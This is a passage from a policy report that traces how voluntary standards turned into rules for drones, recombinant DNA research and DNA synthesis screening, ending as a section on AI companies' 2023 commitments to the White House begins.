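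The FAA also chose not to require manufacturers to supply maintenance instructions, though it encouraged them to. Some commenters had wanted these instructions so that pilots could tell whether a drone was safe to fly. The FAA observed that many manufacturers, including the Chinese company DJI, already provided such guidance, and suggested that drones that came with it might be cheaper to insure. Commercial pilots are legally required to inspect their drones even if the manufacturer hasn't explained how.

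For years, voluntary FAA guidance advised hobbyists to stay below 400 feet, keep their aircraft in sight and avoid places such as schools and hospitals. The agency chose not to take action against people who followed this advice. Part 107 later set the same height limit for commercial pilots and also required them to keep their aircraft in sight. The FAA probably did not just copy the guidance into law, since it had first proposed a limit of 500 feet for commercial flights.

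### A rule for flights out of sight

Part 107 requires operators to keep a drone in sight, which rules out long delivery routes and makes it hard to inspect a pipeline. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that it could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, but that much depends on getting the safety arrangements right.

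When a drone flies out of the pilot's sight, it needs equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. In 2015 the FAA found that the collision-avoidance equipment used in larger aircraft was too big and heavy for small drones. F38 now has a standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, F3442, and published a guide to testing such systems in 2025. The FAA didn't need standards like these in 2016 because it required the pilot to watch the drone, but that reasoning doesn't apply to flights under Part 108, where the drone can be out of sight.

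ASTM started preparing standards for Part 108 before the FAA had published its proposal. A Wing representative cited in Autonomy Global's *Developing ASTM Standards to Support FAA's Future Part 108 Rules* said the aim was to have standards ready when the rule arrived. Starting early could save companies a long wait, but F38 took a similar risk in 2010, and the committee may again write standards for a rule that the FAA then changes.

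A change to the proposal's right-of-way provisions could affect which standards are adequate. Many crewed aircraft carry equipment that broadcasts their position. Under the proposal, those that don't would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and those flying over the most densely populated areas. If the final rule keeps this arrangement, a drone could in many places rely on receiving other aircraft's signals. If the FAA drops it, the drone would also have to detect small aeroplanes that send no signal, perhaps with radar or cameras, and a standard that covers only receiving signals would not be adequate.

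The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and a later GAO report found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. On 3 December, Ryan reported that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* already regard the rule as a starting point for commercial growth.

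Even after a rule is final, manufacturers may not know which standards they can use. The FAA accepted F3586 about 19 months after the remote identification rule came out. If Part 108 came out in December 2026 and acceptance took as long, manufacturers would wait until the middle of 2028, though ASTM's early start might shorten the delay.

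## Did the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s keep Congress from legislating?

Unlike drone companies, the biologists who first spliced genes needed no permission to start work, and they asked for rules themselves. They joined pieces of DNA from different sources to make recombinant DNA, which they usually put into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the DNA and may then produce a substance it didn't make before, such as insulin.

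### A pause, a conference and a set of guidelines

At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. E. coli, the bacterium that most laboratories used, also lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed an experiment of this kind, led the academy's committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to hold off on experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

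About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. On the third evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. The next morning they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. If so, they shared two motives with firms, fear of liability and fear of outside control.

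A new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, met the following day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, the NIH replaced the statement with stricter guidelines of its own.

So scientists, not companies, wrote the first rules. Academic biologists compete for discoveries and grants instead of customers, and most depended on federal money, which gave the NIH a power over them that no trade association has over its members. But they wanted to get on with their experiments. A critic complained that one draft of the guidelines was "tailored to fit particular experiments that are already on the drawing boards", although only a few members of the committee were doing such work. Biotechnology companies are more comparable to carmakers and drone manufacturers, and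 they had to decide whether to follow rules that academics had written for themselves.

### How the containment grades worked

The guidelines sorted experiments by estimated risk and required stronger containment for the riskier ones. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. It had four grades, which the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a study for Congress, summarised in 1981:

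| Grade | Typical requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | No public access, a biohazard sign, a steriliser in the building |
| P3 | Air pressure below that outside, filtered vacuum lines, safety cabinets |
| P4 | Airlocks, decontaminated air, sealed glove boxes, a shower room |

Biological containment means using organisms that are unlikely to survive if they escape the laboratory. The lowest of its three levels called for a weakened strain such as E. coli K-12, which laboratories had kept since the 1920s. The second called for strains that sunlight or detergent would easily kill. Nobody had yet developed an organism that met the third.

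The two kinds of containment multiply each other's effect. If one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and one in a million of those survives outside, only one in a trillion does both, assuming the two chances are independent. A laboratory with simpler equipment, which lets out one in 10,000, could match this with a strain of which one in 100 million survives outside.

The weak point was the grading of hazards, because nobody knew how dangerous any of these organisms would be. Fredrickson, the former NIH director, describes the committee in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

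The guidelines also prohibited some experiments unless the NIH made an exception. These included releasing an engineered organism into the environment and growing more than 10 litres of culture without proof that the DNA was free of harmful sequences. The 10-litre limit mattered most to companies, which would need far larger tanks to make a product.

### Grant holders had to comply, and companies could choose

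The NIH could suspend or end the funding of anyone who broke the guidelines, even though they were not regulations. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply them to all such work, including projects funded by others. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, recalls in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the NIH restricted Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

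Making funding conditional on the guidelines did not guarantee that researchers followed them. The technology office counted only three known violations by 1981, but it could not tell whether researchers were complying or violations were going undetected. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that not knowing the rules seemed "almost chic" among the younger researchers.

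Companies that took no NIH money faced no such penalty. About 30 industry representatives met the NIH director in June 1976, three weeks before the guidelines came out. Some companies had already begun research, but the representatives hesitated to promise compliance because they wanted to protect trade secrets. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes a government plan to encourage compliance, under which the patent office would process applications faster if applicants certified that they followed the guidelines, in whole or in part.

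*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that most companies eventually decided to comply. Genentech and Eli Lilly, for example, submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee. Companies had reason to cooperate because courts would probably have used the guidelines to judge negligence, and Congress might still have passed a law. Compliance was also fairly cheap for drug makers, which already had to take similar precautions to keep their products pure, so some may have changed their practices little.

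It is much harder to establish whether companies did what they said. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence of industrial non-compliance, but few people were checking. The NIH had made at least one inspection, and from September 1980 each company's own biosafety committee decided whether its facilities met the standard. In May 1979 the advisory committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, kept the voluntary approach. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve industrial projects that it had no power to control.

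### Cambridge passes a law of its own

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the dispute in the summer of 1976 because of Harvard's plan for a special laboratory. It voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It also set up a review board of residents. After 75 hours of testimony, the board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance based on the board's recommendations. Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

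This is a clear case of hardening, because Cambridge took guidelines that bound only grant holders, added to them and made the result law. The city later made the law easier to keep up to date. Under the version in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the guidelines' definitions take effect locally if the health commissioner doesn't act on them within 60 days. By contrast, a federal regulation that incorporates a standard stays tied to one edition.

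Other cities and several states considered or passed their own rules. Researchers worried that they would face different requirements in every town, which gave many of them a reason to want a federal law.

### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

Officials and politicians also worried about the gap in the guidelines' coverage. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford in 1976 that the risks were not limited to federally funded research. Kennedy had already complained that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi's *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not be used to regulate all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new statute.

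Members of the 95th Congress introduced 12 bills. Of the leading bills, Kennedy's was the toughest. It would have created an 11-member national commission, with six members from outside biology, to license laboratories and send inspectors. Scientists who broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opposed the bill. Representative Paul Rogers offered a milder bill in the House. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's paper for Rogers's subcommittee, describes it as a two-year measure that would extend the NIH safety requirements to all public and private work. Rogers's bill would have made the guidelines law more or less directly.

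Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national rules. Within months, scientists were lobbying hard against Kennedy's bill because they disliked its controls and feared it would still let states and cities impose stricter ones. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules, and withdrew its support from Rogers's original bill when an amendment weakened that clause. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harley Staggers, a House committee chairman, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had helped call for the 1974 pause but came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation.

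Kennedy's bill and a revised version of Rogers's both cleared their committees. Neither reached the floor.

### Self-governance, lobbying or a smaller risk?

The technology office said support for a law weakened because the NIH committee had taken on a larger role, scientists had come to believe the risks were lower, and scientists had lobbied against the bills.

The first explanation is the least convincing. The NIH broadened its committee's expertise and responsibilities in September 1976, five months before the first of the 12 bills, so that change can't easily explain why Congress lost interest in late 1977. The guidelines also hadn't solved the problem the bills were meant to fix. Companies had no procedure for registering projects with the NIH until December 1978, after the bills had died.

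The new evidence on risk fits the timing much better. In 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, reported experiments suggesting that E. coli K-12 carrying recombinant DNA posed no danger to people. His opinion carried weight because in 1974 he had argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the alleged hazards were unsubstantiated. Another study suggested that genes sometimes move between simple and complex organisms in nature, which made the technique look less novel.

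The effects of the lobbying and of the evidence on risk are hard to separate, because scientists used the evidence to lobby and circulated some of the reports in draft. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, thought it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm decided that the work could be safe. Some other governments still regulated the work after estimates of risk fell. Cambridge extended its ordinance in 1981, when one councillor insisted that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. By 1990 Britain had given a government body statutory authority over the technology. The most likely explanation is that the new evidence made the lobbying persuasive, and that without the lobbying Congress might have passed something like Rogers's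 modest bill.

The pre-emption model allows for this outcome. Suppose a law is worth 100 to citizens, the existing guidelines are worth 60, and a campaign costs 30. Replacing the guidelines with the law would gain citizens 40, which is more than the campaign costs, so they campaign. If the danger then turns out to be 30% smaller, the law is worth 70 and the guidelines 42. The gain falls to 28, which is less than the campaign costs, even though nobody has strengthened the guidelines.

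The guidelines probably made it easier for Congress to give up on legislating. In June 1978 six senators, including Kennedy and Javits, wrote to Califano that legislation was unlikely to pass and asked him to fix the system's deficiencies under existing law. Their letter is some evidence that the guidelines displaced legislation, but it is weaker evidence than NHTSA's decision on automatic braking, because the senators wrote after the bills had stalled and did not claim that the guidelines made a law unnecessary.

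Califano tried to do as they asked by telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require companies to follow the guidelines if they wanted approval for products made with recombinant DNA. Several commenters questioned whether the agency had the legal power to do this, and officials drafted procedures for voluntary compliance instead. A 1980 Senate bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

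### Looser guidelines, and products under existing laws

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months, but they included no procedure for revising them, and the NIH took two and a half years to replace them. Walters suspects that the prospect of legislation slowed the revision. Still, he estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules together set research back by two or three years at most. The guidelines also did some commercial harm. Two European groups got a head start of about a year while the guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus.

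The revised guidelines of December 1978 exempted some experiments and relaxed containment for most others. After further changes in 1980, about 97% of permitted experiments no longer needed federal registration or review. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. The next year the advisory committee voted 17–3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

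As companies moved from experiments to products, they came under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The FDA already intended to require a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to an approved drug. The Environmental Protection Agency could regulate a "chemical substance", but in December 1977 its administrator told the Senate that it was unclear whether this included a living organism with recombinant DNA. Two weeks later the agency stated that the definition did not exclude life forms. Workplace safety law was of little use against still-hypothetical hazards, because the Supreme Court had required regulators to show a significant risk.

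In 1986 the White House decided, in its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, that the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture would regulate biotechnology products mainly through existing laws. The government also set up a committee to coordinate the agencies, but by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend until the committee was reformed. Compliance with the NIH guidelines remained a condition of funding, and the government later used the same method for orders of synthetic DNA.

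## Why did screening of DNA orders take so long to become a requirement?

Researchers can now type a DNA sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post, whereas the biologists who first spliced genes had to take it from living things. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that scientists with federal funding be required to buy only from companies that screen these orders for dangerous material. The White House issued such a policy on 5 November 2026, and it won't be in full force until October 2027. For most of the twenty years in between, the largest suppliers screened orders voluntarily.

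### What screening involves

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A synthesis company builds the chain the customer specifies, from a short strand to a whole gene. Its customers include universities, drug companies and contract research firms. Some manufacturers sell benchtop machines that let customers make DNA in their own laboratories.

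To screen an order, a company uses software to compare the DNA sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it checks who the customer is. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to study a dangerous virus, so a match doesn't mean anything is wrong. An expert reviews it and, if it is a real concern, the company asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer works at a legitimate institution. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or contact the authorities.

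False alarms make screening DNA orders expensive. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a month, of which ten deserve investigation. If the software flags 1% of the harmless orders, the staff must review about 1,000 false alarms to find those ten.

It is also hard to decide what belongs in the database. Governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens, but some genes in listed viruses are harmless, and organisms that aren't on any list can have dangerous genes. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous.

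### Smallpox DNA by post

The industry began to worry a few years before the advisory board did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this concern to 2002, when scientists in New York State showed they could make live poliovirus from synthetic material. Blue Heron Biotech, a supplier founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen orders. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared they might unknowingly help someone commit a felony.

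In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA, which arrived at a house in London. The fragment was less than 0.05% of the virus's genome, and the reporter had asked scientists how to keep the risk as low as possible. But the article revealed that many suppliers screened their orders only some of the time or not at all.

That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before somebody caused a disaster and Congress passed another law like the one on smallpox. The consortium worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

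A group of German suppliers then drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would review worrying matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster system without expert review. It would automatically compare orders with a chosen list of worrying sequences, which the two firms would keep updating. Critics objected that it would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and the firms withdrew it within months. The stricter standard won without a regulator choosing it. One likely reason is that a scandal caused by one careless supplier would have hurt them all.

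On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its Harmonized Screening Protocol kept the human review. Members agreed to screen every gene order and customer, keep records for at least eight years, and obey the relevant laws. They also reserved the right to refuse an order and notify the authorities.

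### Did the industry copy the government?

Accounts differ on whether the protocol or the federal guidance came first. According to the abstract of the history by Epstein and colleagues, the government issued guidance in 2010 and the industry then turned it into standards. The consortium also later described the protocol's first version as a response to the 2010 guidance.

The industry protocol came before the government guidance. *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's founding announcement, lists the protocol's five parts. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance eight days later, on 27 November 2009, and the final version in October 2010.

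The two texts probably resemble each other because the two sides had been talking. The consortium's founders had been consulting the FBI and other departments for more than three years, and federal agencies had been preparing the guidance since 2007. The texts were published eight days apart, which is too short a time for either side to have worked from the other's published text.

Still, the government built on what companies were already doing. HHS's draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) says its recommendations were designed to fit easily into "providers' existing protocols". The draft applied only to DNA above a certain length. HHS dropped that limit in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), partly because most suppliers already screened all their orders for double-stranded DNA.

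After 2010, the consortium's protocol and the federal guidance influenced each other. The consortium wrote its 2017 protocol partly to help members comply with the federal guidance. That protocol allowed members to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories, and HHS used the same term when it revised its guidance in 2023. The consortium revised its protocol again in September 2024 to match the newer federal documents.

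### Thirteen years of voluntary guidance

The 2006 advisory board had recommended mandatory common screening standards for companies, as well as the funding condition. The officials who considered its report chose voluntary guidance instead. They reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed, and would not require a new regulatory body. The guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants.

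Some people in the industry were relieved to have a common baseline, while others thought it was lower than the standard they already met. The pre-emption model predicts the reverse, that government will demand more than firms have offered. But the model describes a government acting under public pressure. Chemical makers and nuclear utilities had faced such pressure after Bhopal and Three Mile Island, whereas DNA suppliers had faced only a newspaper story and some alarming experiments.

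Voluntary screening may have made a mandate seem less urgent. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that compliance with the guidance was widespread. The evidence for this explanation is only moderate, because the officials who chose guidance over a mandate cited flexibility and did not argue that companies were already doing enough. The institute also noted that federal grantees made up a very large share of American customers, so a condition on federal funding would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply.

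HHS had promised to review the guidance regularly. It held meetings in 2018, after Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, but the review lapsed. HHS restarted it in August 2020 and finished in October 2023. The new version covered RNA as well as DNA, much shorter sequences, benchtop machines, and harmful genes from unregulated organisms. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the HHS office responsible for the guidance, also lists new recommendations for customers, including checking that anyone they pass such material to has a legitimate use for it.

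States tried to move faster. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certification, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology trade association opposed it, partly because companies might face different rules in every state, and the sponsors withdrew it. California passed a narrower law in 2022. It required the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards, and directed universities to consider adopting the consortium's criteria. The law hardened those criteria only modestly, because it named them but did not oblige anyone to follow them.

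### A change of president interrupts the funding condition

Concern about artificial intelligence finally led the White House to act. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI treated the technology's use in biology as a security risk and directed officials to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, followed in April. Researchers who wanted federal money would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The National Institutes of Health had used the same kind of funding condition for its recombinant DNA guidelines.

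Suppliers only had to declare that they screened DNA orders. The executive order had assigned the technical specifications to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the stress tests to the Department of Homeland Security. Neither agency had finished when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework by August, with stronger enforcement. He also asked for a plan by November to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Both deadlines passed. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues reported that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied. Some believed the 2023 guidance was still in effect, and others thought the 2024 framework had replaced it and then been withdrawn.

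Both administrations wanted stricter screening, so opposition probably doesn't explain the delay. The condition was based on executive orders, which a new president can cancel on taking office, and the Trump administration wanted to write its own version.

### What the 2026 policy requires

The new policy came out 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that has long campaigned for better screening, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

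| Document | Who has to follow it | Records | Who checks the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Members, by agreement | 8 years | The consortium, on entry |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Nobody | 8 years | Nobody |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Nobody | 3 years, or 8 if possible | Nobody |
| White House framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal funding | 3 years | Suppliers themselves |
| White House policy, 2026 | Buyers with federal funding | 8 years | NIST |

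The main requirements of the industry's protocol have therefore become a condition of funding, including the requirement to keep records for eight years. That figure may not come from the protocol, since HHS based its own eight-year recommendation on the time limit for prosecuting a bioweapons offence. The independent testing is new. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, write the standards, and run mock attacks on both suppliers and screening systems. A benchtop machine will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

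The penalties apply to buyers. A buyer who violates the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the government can also use the law against defrauding it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control how all their laboratories buy DNA. Suppliers aren't legally required to seek certification, but without it they can't sell to anyone with federal life-science funding.

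Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all their orders but cannot force them to. Even so, it could reach a large part of the market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life-science research. The share of DNA orders it funds is different, because drug companies are also among the biggest customers.

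The policy may also be hard to carry out. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president could revise the whole policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomed the policy and hoped that suppliers would now screen every customer, though he expected it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers.

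Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University praised the voluntary guidance in 2010 and argued against stricter oversight, but in 2021 she testified for Maryland's bill. In 2026 she considered screening necessary but also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well.

### How well do companies screen?

When the consortium began, its five founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The companies' figure is 17 years old and covered only gene-length DNA, which had been a small part of the market a few years earlier. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, but its share of capacity may not have grown, because the industry was expanding too.

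Joining the consortium demands more than signing most pledges, because a company must first demonstrate that it can screen orders. After that, the consortium requires "no retesting", according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a separate group of researchers from universities, companies and government. A member that passed in 2010 could in principle have let its screening system deteriorate since then.

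Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A high overall rate of screening can overstate the protection it provides, because someone with bad intentions has more reason than other customers to seek out a supplier that doesn't screen.

Researchers have also tested companies directly. In May 2024 a team that included Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill disguised orders connected with a virus that US law controls. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories. The consortium said its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

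The consortium's objection is reasonable, since checking the customer is half of screening and MIT is a credible customer. But it doesn't settle how good the software was, because a shipped order doesn't show whether the company missed the match or noticed it and trusted the buyer. Another 2024 study, based on interviews with 18 companies, found that they treated every purchase as suspect until they had checked it, but that the sensitivity of their methods varied. The study attributed this variation to the lack of standardised oversight.

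In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations, including the DNA suppliers Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, showed that AI design tools could produce harmful sequences that some screening software failed to recognise. They then helped to develop an update, which still missed about 3% of the sequences of concern in a second test. The team had designed those sequences to be difficult to detect, so 3% is not the failure rate for ordinary orders. No law required suppliers to install the update.

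Even under the new policy, there may still be little public evidence of how well suppliers screen orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that criminals can't tell which companies have weak screening. A regulator could safely publish an average score, but naming the companies that failed would direct criminals to them.

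### Why suppliers asked for a mandate

Screening costs money and gives most customers nothing they would pay for. Suppose two companies can each make a gene for $50, but one spends another $5 on screening. If the other sells the gene for $52, the company that screens loses $3 on every order where it matches that price. The same $5 was only 1% of the production cost when the gene cost $500 to make, but it is 10% now.

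Suppliers have seen a similar change. Responding to a 2020 request from HHS, commenters said screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert review of matches did not. The 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

A law covering every supplier would remove this disadvantage. Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks, another biotechnology company, have endorsed screening bills, and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole US market. Their position matches one motive economists found in older industries, where firms that already pay for safety want their rivals to pay as well. The suppliers also have other reasons to support a law, since a disaster would hurt all of them and a company that followed a legal standard would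 be easier to defend in court.

A funding condition only partly solves the problem. A supplier that serves both universities and private companies may find it simplest to screen everybody, but one with only private customers can still skip screening and save the $5. EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025), which draws on discussions with suppliers and their customers, also supports an enforceable framework.

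On 3 June 2026 technologists, life scientists, security specialists and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). AI companies have their own reason to favour a mandate, because their models may help someone design a dangerous sequence, and a supplier that screens can stop the order even if the model's safeguards have failed. DNA suppliers would also pay for the screening, so a mandate would cost AI companies less than it would cost suppliers.

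Some specialists consider screening largely for show. They argue that universities already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA, and that making a working pathogen takes practical skill as well as DNA. But university oversight doesn't cover people outside those institutions, and the argument about skill was stronger in 2010 than it is now, because AI systems can supply some of the missing expertise, as Epstein and colleagues point out.

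### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, whoever pays for the research. The Department of Commerce would list the sequences to screen for. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial testing.

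A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI also wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of the law's passage and review them every two years.

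Mehta and Hopkins support a mandate but warn of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Small suppliers would find the software, experts and audits hardest to afford, and some might have to leave the market. The big suppliers' enthusiasm for a law therefore doesn't prove that the law would be well designed.

The two researchers suggest public NIST standards and a bigger market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers would not have to build their own systems. Free screening software already exists. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, compares orders with its database in encrypted form, which protects customers' trade secrets. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers an open-source alternative. These tools lower the cost of finding matches, but a small company still needs someone who can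 judge them. A bigger screening industry would also benefit from keeping the rules strict, since its sales would depend on them.

### Britain, New Zealand and the European Union

Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to affect suppliers elsewhere, because buyers in the United States account for about 30–40% of global purchases of synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wants federally funded customers will need certification. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A 2024 ISO standard on producing double-stranded DNA also includes screening, which could spare companies from having to prove separately in each country that they screen orders.

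Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American version of 2023. It asks suppliers to verify customers' identities and have them update their details every 18 months. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders and verify customers. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027, when the American funding condition takes full effect.

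## Did AI companies do what they promised in 2023 and 2024?

A DNA supplier makes a fairly specific promise, and an outsider can test it by placing an order. AI companies have promised much more, often in vaguer terms, and do most of the promised work where outsiders can't see it, so researchers have had to judge them mainly by what they publish.

### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to have people attack their models to expose dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model.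 They would reward outsiders for finding flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments, which were looser, concerned research on AI's risks to society and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

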